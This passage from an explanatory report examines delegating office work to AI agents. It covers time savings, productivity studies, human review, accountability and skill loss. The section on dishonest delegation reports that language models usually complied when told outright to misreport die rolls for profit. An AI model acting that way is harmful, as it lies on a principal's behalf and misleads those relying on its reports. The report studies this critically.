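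Interviewees thought that Team Agent should earn its autonomy gradually. How much autonomy they accepted also depended on whether they felt it would reduce their own control. New employees usually start with limited powers too, but Team Agent lacked their social obligations. A recruit who books a pointless meeting with six busy people will feel embarrassed and ask first next time. A good record at scheduling meetings also doesn't show that software can judge when to interrupt an argument, so a team would have to extend its trust one function at a time.

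These teams had unusually good protection. Every member signed a consent form before the agent joined, and anyone could add the tag "#NoAgent" to a message, document or bug to stop the agent from reading it. Friction arose even though the members had agreed to the experiment and worked at a company full of technical staff. Employers who install such an agent without asking for consent or offering a way to opt out will probably see more friction.

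### What workers would hand over

Workers have views about which tasks AI should take over. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers to rate tasks from their own occupations, 171 in all. Drawing on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", they measured how pointless each task felt, using statements such as "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change".

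The more pointless a task felt to workers, the more they wanted AI to do it. An increase of one standard deviation in pointlessness was associated with a 0.39-point increase in their desire to hand the task over, measured on a five-point scale, which is a clear but moderate effect. Tasks within the same job differed in how meaningful they felt. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but recording patients' vital signs less meaningful.

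Workers also thought the tasks they found pointless needed less human involvement. They wanted AI to do them quickly and simply, and cared less about getting explanations from it. Ghia and colleagues conclude that such tasks are natural candidates for delegation. But their examples include processing loan applications and preparing legal documents, which can matter a great deal to the applicant or client even if the worker finds them boring. The researchers note that a task that feels meaningless may still be important, for instance for compliance. They also asked only how much oversight people thought a task needed, and people who are sick of a task may not judge that well.

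Lee and colleagues interviewed people at banks that already leave loan decisions to software. The workers they studied used decision-support, underwriting and scheduling systems rather than chatbots, and the AI's role differed in each field.

| Role | Where | Who makes the decision | What workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Healthcare | The clinician | A way to verify a suggestion |
| Arbiter | Finance | The system | Reasons and alternatives to give the customer |
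| Manager | Scheduling, hiring and similar work | The system, or a person expected to follow it | A way to inspect and challenge its patterns |

A radiologist in the study still regarded the human as "the gold standard" and made the final decision. The bank staff had to tell customers that the system had turned them down.

Only the assistant role closely resembles an employee delegating a task. In the other two, the employer has delegated the task, and the employee explains the result or follows it. The same product could play any of these roles. An agent assists the coordinator when she asks it which customers to call first, but it is in effect directing her work if her manager asks every morning why she didn't follow its list. Lee and colleagues found that software that directs work can displace the conversations through which people used to negotiate and learn their work. A crew member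 at a chain might once have argued with a supervisor about a bad shift, but may now need to see several weeks of the software's schedules to show that it keeps giving the same people the worst shifts.

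## Does delegating to AI save time or raise output?

Delegating a task to an AI tool saves time if

briefing time + checking time + (chance of an error × repair time) < time to do the task by hand

Suppose the sales coordinator needs 60 minutes to make a report herself. She can brief an agent in 5 minutes and check its work in 15, and one report in five has an error that takes her 40 minutes to fix. On average, delegating takes her 5 + 15 + 0.2 × 40 = 28 minutes, so she saves 32. A more complicated report might take 35 minutes to check and have an error half the time. Delegating it would take 5 + 35 + 0.5 × 40 = 60 minutes on average, so she would save no time.

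How much time the coordinator saves depends heavily on how long she spends checking each report. With a 15-minute check, she saves time unless every report is wrong, but with a 35-minute check, she saves time only if the agent is right more than half the time. Charts are therefore good candidates for delegation, because a bad chart often looks bad, while checking a contract summary properly means reading the contract. Epoch AI's staff would have rejected or sent back the agents' work on every task in their trial. At that error rate, the coordinator would save nothing even with the 15-minute check.

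The rule overstates the benefit of delegating because it leaves out the errors she misses and the time she spends setting up the agent. A wrong total that reaches the board takes far more than 40 minutes to fix, and much of that time is other people's. If she spends two hours writing a skill for the report and saves 32 minutes a week, she breaks even on the fourth Friday.

The rule is too strict in another respect, because it compares delegation with doing the task by hand, and she would never have made some of these reports by hand. An analysis of refunds by region may well be worth 20 minutes of her time even though it saves her none. AI may raise an employer's output without saving time, or the reverse.

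### Less time on email

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a randomised trial that Microsoft and 66 large firms ran between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the 7,137 workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that at the time summarised meetings and drafted emails on request. The trial therefore tested an earlier kind of tool than today's agents. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, but they measured time with software logs instead of asking workers for their impressions.

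Before the trial, the average participant spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Workers who received Copilot spent 1.3 hours less, including those who hardly opened it. Those who used it in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours, or 31%. A later version of the paper reports a saving of about two hours for the 80% of workers with access who used the tool. These figures differ because they average the effect over different people. The lowest is probably the most relevant to an employer considering licences for everyone, since the employer would also pay for the unused ones.

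Workers used Copilot most in video meetings, yet they spent as long in meetings as before. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people first change the parts of their work that they can change alone. A worker can answer email faster without anyone's agreement, but everyone in a meeting has to agree to shorten it. The trial could not test this explanation well, because the median participant had only one close colleague with a licence.

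The researchers also found no clear increase in the number of documents workers wrote and no sign that they had taken on different tasks. So it isn't known what they did with the time. The logs cover Microsoft's applications and would look much the same whether someone spent two free hours visiting a customer or went home early.

Two years later, with much better tools, people describe a similar pattern. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports for Gallup that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort.

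The savings are also very unequal. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 American adults in summer 2026, found that a third of workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week. The 9% who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all hours saved, so an average such as the adoption tracker's 53 minutes a week describes few workers. Savings were larger among people with more education, income and seniority. Perhaps senior people have more tasks that suit AI, or more freedom to choose which tasks to hand over.

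All these survey figures depend on people knowing how long a task would have taken without AI, and they may not. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with experienced programmers working on code they knew well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's finding that the programmers were 19% slower with AI. The commentator Dubach writes in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* that they had believed they were faster.

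*AI boosts worker productivity*, by Eastwood for the MIT Sloan School of Management, covers a different study of programmers. The 19% figure is out of date because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's. METR's later estimates could not reliably establish the current gains. People may still be no better at judging their own speed.

The same doubt applies to Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*, which reports that in May 2026, 65% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI saw a positive effect on their productivity. Among AI users, the share was 45% for those with one or two uses and 90% for those with seven or more. Using AI in more ways may bring larger gains, but people who benefit from it will also look for more uses.

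### Doubling the pull requests

The best evidence on teams concerns programmers, because software companies keep unusually detailed records of who produced what. A study by He and colleagues looked at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year. They measured output by the number of merged *pull requests*, which are sets of code changes submitted for review before they become part of the product. The company supplied data on 802 developers but took no part in the analysis.

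The company doubled pull requests per active developer, though only in the tenth month. The average rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for all of this increase. He et al. compared each developer's change with that of coworkers in the same month and attributed a gain of about 1.5 times to AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and could have come from better models, AI tools missing from the logs or something unrelated.

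Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and grew further as they used it more. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Productive developers also have more work to give the tool, so a light user who doubled their use would not necessarily catch up.

The records suggest that padding wasn't the main cause of the increase in pull requests, although a target like this encourages it, as MedTech Corp's quota of 200 queries did. The simplest way to pad the count is to split one pull request into several, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. One reason for the difference from MedTech Corp may be that a colleague normally reviews a pull request, whereas nobody there had to read the queries.

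The developers also worked a little more. Their active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. He and his colleagues estimate that the extra days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. That is about $19 per pull request, or $37 per additional pull request if AI caused the whole increase in pull requests. Both figures exclude other tools and the time people spent reviewing the code, but they are small compared with a programmer's pay.

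Reviewers carried more of the burden. The company's number of pull requests tripled while its number of reviewers grew by half, so each had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and AI reviewers covered much of the rest. By the break-even rule, the company protected its savings partly by reducing the time people spent checking. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring, but developers only reverse a faulty change if someone notices the problem.

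This setting favoured AI because it had no spending limits and plenty of new code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022. In older ones, the estimated increase was 12%, too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

### More code, few extra releases

Code in a pull request has to go through further stages before it becomes part of a product that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed work through those stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier.

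| Stage of production | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Excluding agents that work on their own, AI raised commits by 140%, far more than the 30% rise in releases. The usual figure for coding is 180%, which slightly exaggerates the contrast because it includes those agents. Eastwood notes that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for these agents, which cannot release software directly.

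Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to *weak links*. People still have to review the code, test it and decide whether it is ready, and they do this about as fast as before. In the researchers' model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate the *elasticity of substitution* between these two inputs at 0.25, which is low, so extra code can do little to make up for scarce human effort.

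Suppose X is the code arriving at a stage and H is the human effort there, with equal weights and both starting at 1. Output is then (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. Once the code has doubled, writing it even faster adds very little output, so the company would do better to help its reviewers.

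An office can run into the same limit. If the head of sales has only an hour on Friday to read reports, getting five from the coordinator instead of one will not lead to five times as many decisions.

The limit isn't fixed, since AI can also do some of the reviewing, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied. According to Eastwood, Demirer suggests that companies could form smaller teams and move people towards the later stages. However, Demirer and colleagues found more new applications across four large marketplaces since mid-2025 but no increase in total use during the applications' first three months. Either many of the new applications are poor, or people take time to find the good ones.

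The study leaves out software that companies make for themselves. The chemical plant's program for monitoring filtration rates would never appear in an app store, but it may be worth more to its owner than most apps that do. The 30% figure could be too low for ordinary employees who build their own tools.

### Sales, profits and growth

Few executives have seen AI affect their company's results. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026, 89% said AI had had no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. They expected AI to raise productivity over the next three years by 1.4% on average, and by 2.25% in the United States. Office agents were not widely available for most of the three years before the survey, so the results reflect the effects of assistants more than those of delegation.

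The time saved in the adoption tracker was 2.2% of work hours. Even if all of it became extra output, sales per employee would rise by only about 2%, which a price change or one large customer could easily hide.

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August 2026, eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. But 37% said it had contributed to their organisation's operating profit, the same share as a year earlier, according to ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*. The 37% includes respondents who reported a contribution of any size, so the gains at their companies may have grown even though the share did not.

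Executives' forecasts about AI have a poor record so far. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* compares two of the surveys. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's head count within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said that it had. Even so, 39% expected a reduction in the following year. The productivity forecasts that Yotzov and colleagues collected may also prove too high, although the predicted gain is modest, at 1.4% over three years.

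The economist Jason Furman described the signs of economy-wide productivity gains from AI as "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026). He estimated that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%. That increase came from spending on construction and equipment, and didn't depend on anyone delegating work to AI.

### Where the time goes

Bottlenecks are the best-supported explanation for why large gains on tasks turn into small gains for companies. Demirer and colleagues observed the effect shrinking from one stage to the next, and He and colleagues found work piling up in front of reviewers, as the theory predicts. There is less evidence from other kinds of office work. Meeting times did not change in Microsoft's trial, which fits the explanation, but the trial did not follow any piece of work through to a customer.

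People may also fill the time they save with more work, as Ranganathan and Ye argue in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026). The longer hours at He and colleagues' company fit this. So does a report, covered in Moore's *The goal can't simply be AI usage* (2026), that people using AI work up to 90 extra minutes a day. But "up to" describes the most extreme case, and people who were already busy may be more likely to use AI. Filling saved time with more work would explain why employees don't feel less busy, but not why profits hardly move. Extra work should raise output unless much of it has little value, as when a coordinator makes five reports where one would do.

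Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Companies, meanwhile, can't count saved hours that staff keep to themselves, and sales figures don't capture improvements such as a clearer contract or a better-checked forecast. Some of the apparent drop in gains from individuals to companies must therefore come from poor measurement. The GitHub study is less open to this objection because it counted output at every stage. Usage figures are also a poor measure of output. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but it is very unlikely that OpenAI's lawyers were completing 13 times as much legal work.

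The most hopeful explanation is that the gains are delayed, which Kapoor and colleagues would expect if the pace depends on how fast organisations change. Companies spent heavily on computers from the 1970s to the 1990s but, as He and colleagues note, saw the benefits only later, once they had also reorganised work and trained people. AI could follow the same course. But people can use this argument to excuse any disappointing result by saying that the gains will come later.

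He and colleagues offer a partial test, because they could see how long each developer had been using AI. The average gain was 1.32 times after three months, 1.27 after six and 1.41 after nine, so time alone did little. The developers who gained most stood out for how much they used the tools. The small gain in older code also suggests that some companies will wait longer than others to benefit. An insurer whose systems have built up over decades has far more to untangle than a start-up before the same agent is much use.

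## Who checks the work, and who answers for it?

Checking is often the most time-consuming part of delegating a task, so people who want to save more time tend to cut it first. Employers still depend on these checks. Many let AI do the work only if a person reviews and approves the result, which they call keeping a "human in the loop".

### ALEX-3, your direct report

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026), Wiles, Hsu and colleagues tested whether reviewers behave differently when an employer presents an AI tool as a colleague. Wiles works at Boston University and the others at the consulting firm BCG. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, about 85% of them in the United States. Of all those surveyed, 23% said their employer already listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts.

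About a week later, 857 of the managers returned for an experiment, and 813 passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. HR managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. The researchers randomly varied what they told managers about the documents' author.

| Author | What managers read | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool | They had used an AI tool to draft the documents | 261 |
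| AI employee | ALEX-3, an AI on the organisation chart, had reported to them for six months | 274 |
| Human employee | Alex, a recent hire on the organisation chart, had reported to them for six months | 278 |

The main outcome was an *F1 score*, which combines recall (the share of planted errors a manager caught) with precision (the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a manager can't score well by flagging everything. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article for an MIT research group, calls the result a drop in "monitoring intensity". That goes further than the data, because the score measures what managers found, not how long or hard they looked.

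Across all 813 managers, the label made no significant difference to any main outcome. The average F1 score was 0.48 for the AI tool and almost the same for ALEX-3 and Alex.

The label did seem to matter to managers whose firms already listed AI agents on their charts. Their score was 0.44 for the AI tool and about 0.07 lower for the AI employee, a fall of 16%. That means they caught roughly 37% of the planted errors when they thought a tool had written the documents and 30% when they thought ALEX-3 had, so they missed most errors either way. Four minutes per document is not long, but a busy manager may well spend less.

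These managers also took less responsibility for the documents. Out of 100 points of accountability, they gave themselves about 42 and ALEX-3 about 27, while managers in the AI-tool group gave themselves 51 and the AI 19. Krass reports that one manager told the researchers in an interview about an agent called Kevin, and said that when something goes wrong there, people ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

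Nearly every manager wanted somebody else to review the documents too when asking didn't affect their rewards. The researchers then changed the rules so that managers who asked for another review gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more. At firms with agents on their charts, 50% of the AI-tool group still asked, compared with about 72% of the AI-employee group. "They're just kind of kicking it down the road," Wiles said in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*.

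A kinder reading is that these managers were right to ask for help, since most of them had missed more than half of the errors. The draft's measure of whether managers asked for help when they needed it was higher when the AI was labeled an employee than when it was labeled a tool. In a real office, a second reviewer might have found the errors the first one missed, but the experiment ended before any second review.

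### How much the 16% can bear

This figure comes from a small group of managers. If 23% of those who submitted reviews worked at firms with agents on their charts, as in the survey, there were about 55 of them for each label. The estimated difference between the label's effect at these firms and at others is 0.084 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.16, so the true difference could be trivial or about twice the estimate. The statistical evidence is stronger for the extra reviews and weaker for the shift in accountability.

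The 16% comes from a draft dated March 2026. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Heil, 2026), a newsletter post about a later version, gives the fall as 17% and notes that the split by organisation chart was not the main one the researchers had registered in advance. The public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard et al., 2026), lists the outcomes but doesn't mention the split, and the full analysis plan is private. Researchers who divide a sample in several ways are more likely to find a striking difference by chance. Wiles and her co-authors also divided managers by daily AI use, industry and company size, and found no similar pattern. They take this as evidence that the organisation chart itself matters, but it also means the headline result came from one of four splits.

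The experiment also didn't randomly assign managers to firms with agents on their charts. Those firms were larger, and their managers held less senior posts on average, so the results can't establish that adding an agent to the chart makes managers careless.

An employer could still reasonably act on it, because dropping the job title is easy and there is little reason to keep it. The title did not make managers keener to adopt AI, although about 90% were already keen.

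### Checks that cannot find the error

Kropp, one of the BCG researchers, thinks people working with "AI employees" were essentially becoming lazier, according to Fortune (2026). People can also miss mistakes when they work hard at checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents, ran tests and inspected the results. They often failed to produce the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect, and sometimes misread useful evidence they did produce.

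The sales coordinator could do the same by adding up the regional figures in her Friday report and finding that they match the total. She can't detect a missing region this way, because the total leaves it out too.

Participants were about equally confident on every task, even though they caught far more defects on some than on others, so an employer learns little by asking reviewers whether they are confident. A visible failure could prompt reviewers to look more closely, though the effect did not always last. The worst mistakes may be less visible. Mittal and colleagues found that users expected more severe agent failures to be harder to notice, which is a plausible belief but not a measured detection rate.

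*Over-reliance* means accepting a system's output with less checking than its error rate warrants. Light editing alone doesn't prove over-reliance. American workers kept 66% of AI output with few or no changes, which would be sensible if most of that output was good.

Skipping checks can even be rational for the person who skips them. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it, or delegate it and verify the result. The worker weighs what each option requires of them, while the employer cares about the outcome. A simplified version of the model shows how the worker's best choice can differ from the employer's.

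Suppose one report in five contains an error, checking a report takes 10 minutes, and a coordinator spends 60 minutes on apologies and repairs when an error gets out. If she catches a share r of errors when she checks, checking saves her an average of 0.2 × r × 60 = 12r minutes per report. That is more than the 10 minutes she spends checking only if r is above 83%. A coordinator who would catch 85% of errors therefore checks every report and sends out 3% with an error, while a colleague who would catch 80% checks none and sends out 20% with an error.

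A five-point difference in skill has produced almost seven times as many bad reports. *Delegation and Verification under AI* calls such a jump a *phase transition* and says it does not require laziness or bias. If the same error wastes 400 minutes across the whole company, the company would want both colleagues to check, since even the less skilled one would save it 64 minutes for every 10 he spent checking. He doesn't check because most of the time lost is other people's.

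This suggests that the employer could make checking quicker instead of telling people to be more careful. For instance, the agent could list the regions and number of orders behind each total. The employer could also set aside work time for checks. Punishing errors more heavily would also give people more reason to check, but it might encourage them to hide their errors.

### Six agents and one pair of eyes

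Even a conscientious reviewer can check the work of only so many agents. Suppose the coordinator's agents each work for ten minutes and then need a five-minute check. Checking three agents would fill her day. If she ran six, each would spend half its time waiting for her, and she would have to cut every check to two minutes to eliminate the wait.

Anthropic's employees, whose agents work far longer hours than they do, already face this choice. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in the company's Claude sessions waiting for human input. Some of this waiting is harmless, such as when an agent finishes in the evening and waits until morning. A long wait could even mean that somebody is reading carefully.

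But reviewers are under pressure when agents are waiting for approval. One employee described an "eternal pressure at Anthropic to move as fast as possible", and a reviewer under that pressure can clear the queue by approving work faster. Staff can't read everything their agents produce, but that doesn't mean quality has suffered. Much of the output may be logs and intermediate drafts that nobody needs to read, and a good reviewer would use the available time to check payments, contracts and messages to customers.

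A reviewer has to decide what to skip before knowing where the errors are. The coordinator might sensibly ignore the formatting and study any region whose sales changed by more than a tenth, but that rule wouldn't catch a region missing from the report.

### Passing the work along

When the sender doesn't check AI output, the recipient has to. *Workslop* is AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to correct or complete it. The word became popular through a September 2025 Harvard Business Review article, *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, by Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues at Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp. Of the 1,150 full-time American office workers they surveyed, 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month. Respondents estimated that they spent nearly two hours dealing with each case.

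The extra work is easy to overlook because the people who do it aren't the ones who benefit. If a manager uses AI to write a five-page memo in five minutes instead of an hour, she saves 55 minutes. If four colleagues each need an extra 20 minutes to work out what she wants, they lose 80 minutes in total, but she would still count the memo as a success if she tracked only her own time.

The figure of two hours per case relies on memory, though, and people remember the infuriating memos best. Recipients also had to guess whether AI had written what they received. Colleagues sent one another confused memos and unfinished slides long before ChatGPT, so we can't tell from the survey how much of this burden is new. And BetterUp sells coaching to employers, who are more likely to buy it if they think their staff are working badly together.

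Glean, which sells AI tools for searching company information, surveyed the senders in a larger study, published in June 2026, of 6,000 full-time digital workers in the United States, Britain and Australia. Confluence (2026), a newsletter on AI and leadership, reports that 69% of the AI users admitted passing along work they could not stand behind. This includes people who sent something they believed was wrong and people who could not have explained what they sent. The second group is surely much larger in most offices, and some of its members will have sent good work. The figure also doesn't distinguish people who did it once from those who did it every day.

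Glean's respondents spent 6.4 hours a week on what the study calls "botsitting", which includes giving a tool the same background again, comparing its answers, and checking and repairing them. That is almost as much time as American users spend on AI in total, according to the adoption tracker. Glean may have reached heavier users, or its respondents may have counted more activities. Glean attributes the lost time to AI tools lacking context about the user's company, a problem its own products are meant to solve.

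Neither survey is strong enough to establish how much workslop costs, but both are consistent with the incentives in the coordinator's case. A company can check for itself by asking the people who receive AI-assisted reports how long they spend on them. Most usage dashboards don't show this time because they cover only the sender's side.

### The person nearest the failure

The reviewer can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that in a highly automated system, a human operator with limited control may take the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

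*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to an office. In its example, an agent that services loans proposes freezing some customers' accounts, and a human reviewer approves the freezes. The reviewer handles 300 proposals a day, which leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without breaks.

The paper separates oversight, a safeguard that lets someone stop or override the system, from accountability, which stays with the organisation. The lender is therefore accountable even though a reviewer clicked "approve". The reviewer lacked the information and authority to prevent the failure, so the approvals are evidence that the lender designed its oversight badly. The paper recommends fixing the earlier step, where the agent drew a wrong inference about the customers, instead of asking the reviewer to catch the error.

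A reviewer who misses something is not always a crumple zone. If the coordinator has an hour, the original orders and the power to stop the email, but approves the report unread, she deserves some of the blame. The lender's reviewer had none of these. The bank staff Lee and colleagues interviewed were worse off still, because they had to explain decisions the system had already made.

### Convenient vagueness

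Responsibility can also become unclear at the start, when someone gives the instruction. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), which reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people earned more for reporting higher die rolls, so they could profit by lying. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest.

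Some participants could instead hand the reporting to a machine. When they had to write explicit rules for it, about three-quarters stayed honest. When they only had to set a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, at most 16% were honest. A rule such as "report a six whenever you see a one" is plainly an instruction to cheat. Setting the goal closer to profit has much the same effect, but people don't have to tell the lie themselves or put it into words.

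In other experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language. The language models usually complied when asked to cheat outright, but most human agents refused, even though refusing cost them money. Those models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Better models don't make the finding about vague goals obsolete, because it concerns people.

A die-roll game has tiny stakes, no colleagues and no visible victim, whereas office workers have reputations to protect and most of their tasks offer no obvious reason to lie. But managers do set agents goals of this kind. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* gives the examples of telling an agent to maximise the number of promising sales leads or to fill vacancies faster. The manager names a result and leaves the agent to choose the method, so if the agent exaggerates what a product can do, the manager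 can truthfully say that nobody told it to.

An employer can reduce this temptation by requiring people to write down what the agent must not do. In the experiments, explicit, task-specific prohibitions worked better than general appeals to be ethical. For a sales agent, the prohibition might limit it to a list of permitted claims about delivery dates.

### Who pays

In 2025 the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to Australia's employment department. The report reviewed the system that applies automatic penalties to jobseekers. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published version cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the team had used a generative AI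 model. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

Deloitte, not its software supplier, bore that cost. The department had a contract and, by luck, an expert reader in Rudge, who saw the errors after Deloitte's reviewers and the department had both missed them. So the report had passed more than one human in the loop. A small business that paid for a market report with two invented sources might never find out.

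Air Canada lost a similar argument in 2024, after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$800. BambooHR's *How leaders are redefining org charts around three 'Cruxes of Trust'* cites the case as proof that companies answer for their AI. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot served customers, not staff. But a court probably wouldn't treat an internal agent more leniently if a customer relied on its email.

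No general legal rule exists specifically for AI agents in offices, so older rules mostly apply. Who is responsible depends on who is making the claim and what the claim is.

| Who has a complaint | Who usually answers for it |
|---|---|
| A customer who received wrong or misleading work | The company that supplied it |
| A person whose data the agent misused | The organisation that decided how to use the data |
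| A court that received invented citations | The lawyer who signed the filing, and sometimes the firm |
| An employer whose agent made a costly mistake | The employer, unless its contract with the supplier provides otherwise |

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue it, even if a company calls it an employee. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites two data protection laws, the European Union's GDPR and India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, under which the organisation remains accountable even if a member of staff approved what the agent did. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight, but only for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, and not for a weekly sales report.

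The third row shows the main exception to the idea that the company pays. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Professionals who sign in their own name can't pass responsibility for what they sign to an employer or a supplier.

Suppliers may become easier to sue in Europe, because new EU product liability rules explicitly cover software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. But the rules compensate individuals for things like injury and damage to private property, so a company that lost money because of a wrong total would still have to rely on its contract.

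These rules determine who pays people outside the firm for the harm, but not how the firm treats its own employees afterward. A lender can compensate customers whose accounts it froze, then dismiss the reviewer who had 96 seconds to consider each case. Employment law limits this more in some countries than in others, so a moral crumple zone can persist even where the company is clearly liable.

### One owner for each agent

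Under Wiles's remedy, "every agent is owned by a person", who is responsible if the agent does something wrong. The draft paper also recommends minimum standards for reviewing high-stakes work, and rules that stop people from requesting another review instead of doing their own. Kropp argues that AI needs an owner because it can't be hired or fired, and so can't be accountable.

*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) describes how responsibility for AI in large organisations spreads across technical teams, compliance and legal departments, managers and outside suppliers. Banks and hospitals may have several groups overseeing the same system, with none clearly entitled to switch it off. Giving each system a single owner could solve this problem, and everyone would at least know whom to call when a report goes wrong.

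The experiment gives a reason to doubt that naming an owner is enough. Managers in the AI-employee group had read that ALEX-3 was their own direct report, so it nominally already had an owner. Those at firms with agents on their org charts still caught fewer errors than the AI-tool group and assigned more of the responsibility to the AI. Wiles's proposal goes further, because the owner would know in advance that they would answer for mistakes. Nobody in the experiment faced that prospect, so the experiment didn't test whether it improves checking.

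Threatening people with blame without giving them the means to prevent errors would create another crumple zone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what an organisation should specify for an oversight role, including the task and its purpose, the procedures, how to report and escalate problems, how the reviewer works with other teams, and any limits on time and resources. A policy that states only that "the owner is responsible" omits most of these.

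Time is the easiest limit on checking to calculate. An owner who has five hours a week for checking and spends 15 minutes on each result can check 20 results, which is the output of five agents that each produce four a week. An employer that assigns the same person 50 such agents has decided that 90% of the work will go unchecked. That may be acceptable for meeting summaries, but the employer should answer for the decision.

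The owner also needs to be able to pause the agent, narrow its access and refuse to take on another one. For the sales report, the obvious owner is the coordinator, who knows which regions should appear and may still remember how to build the report by hand. But she doesn't control everything the report depends on. Heil points out that a reviewer can confirm that an answer matches its source without knowing whether anyone keeps the source up to date. If the agent takes its exchange rates from a spreadsheet that a colleague stopped updating in March, someone needs to own the spreadsheet too.

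An employer can test whether ownership works by copying the experiment's method. It could occasionally plant an error in a routine report, such as a missing region, and see whether the owner catches it before the report goes out. If several owners miss it, they probably lack the time, information or authority to catch it, and dismissing one of them won't help the next owner.

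## What happens to workers' skills and to junior jobs?

The sales coordinator can judge her agent's report partly because she used to make it herself. After two years of approving the agent's reports, she may judge them less well, and her successor may never learn how to judge them.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial automation. Engineers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. To take over, the operator needs to understand the process and have practice controlling it. But skills fade without use, and people learn how a plant behaves mainly by running it. Operators therefore get less practice as machines become more reliable, and the faults that remain tend to be the unusual ones that demand the most skill.

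Bainbridge also observed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand. Their old skills hide the problem until people who never did the job replace them. Her remedies included having operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or train on a simulator.

Taking over is easier for the coordinator than for a plant operator, because she rarely has to do it within seconds and can look up a formula she has forgotten. But a report with a missing region looks like any other report, whereas a failing plant usually sets off an alarm. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) applies 1980s research on automation to Anthropic's offices and stresses that automation changes the kind of work people do, not just the amount. He also points out that the company's study doesn't discuss whether keeping its agents busy matters to the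 business. If it matters little, staff could practise while a few agents wait.

### Learning with an assistant that knows the answer

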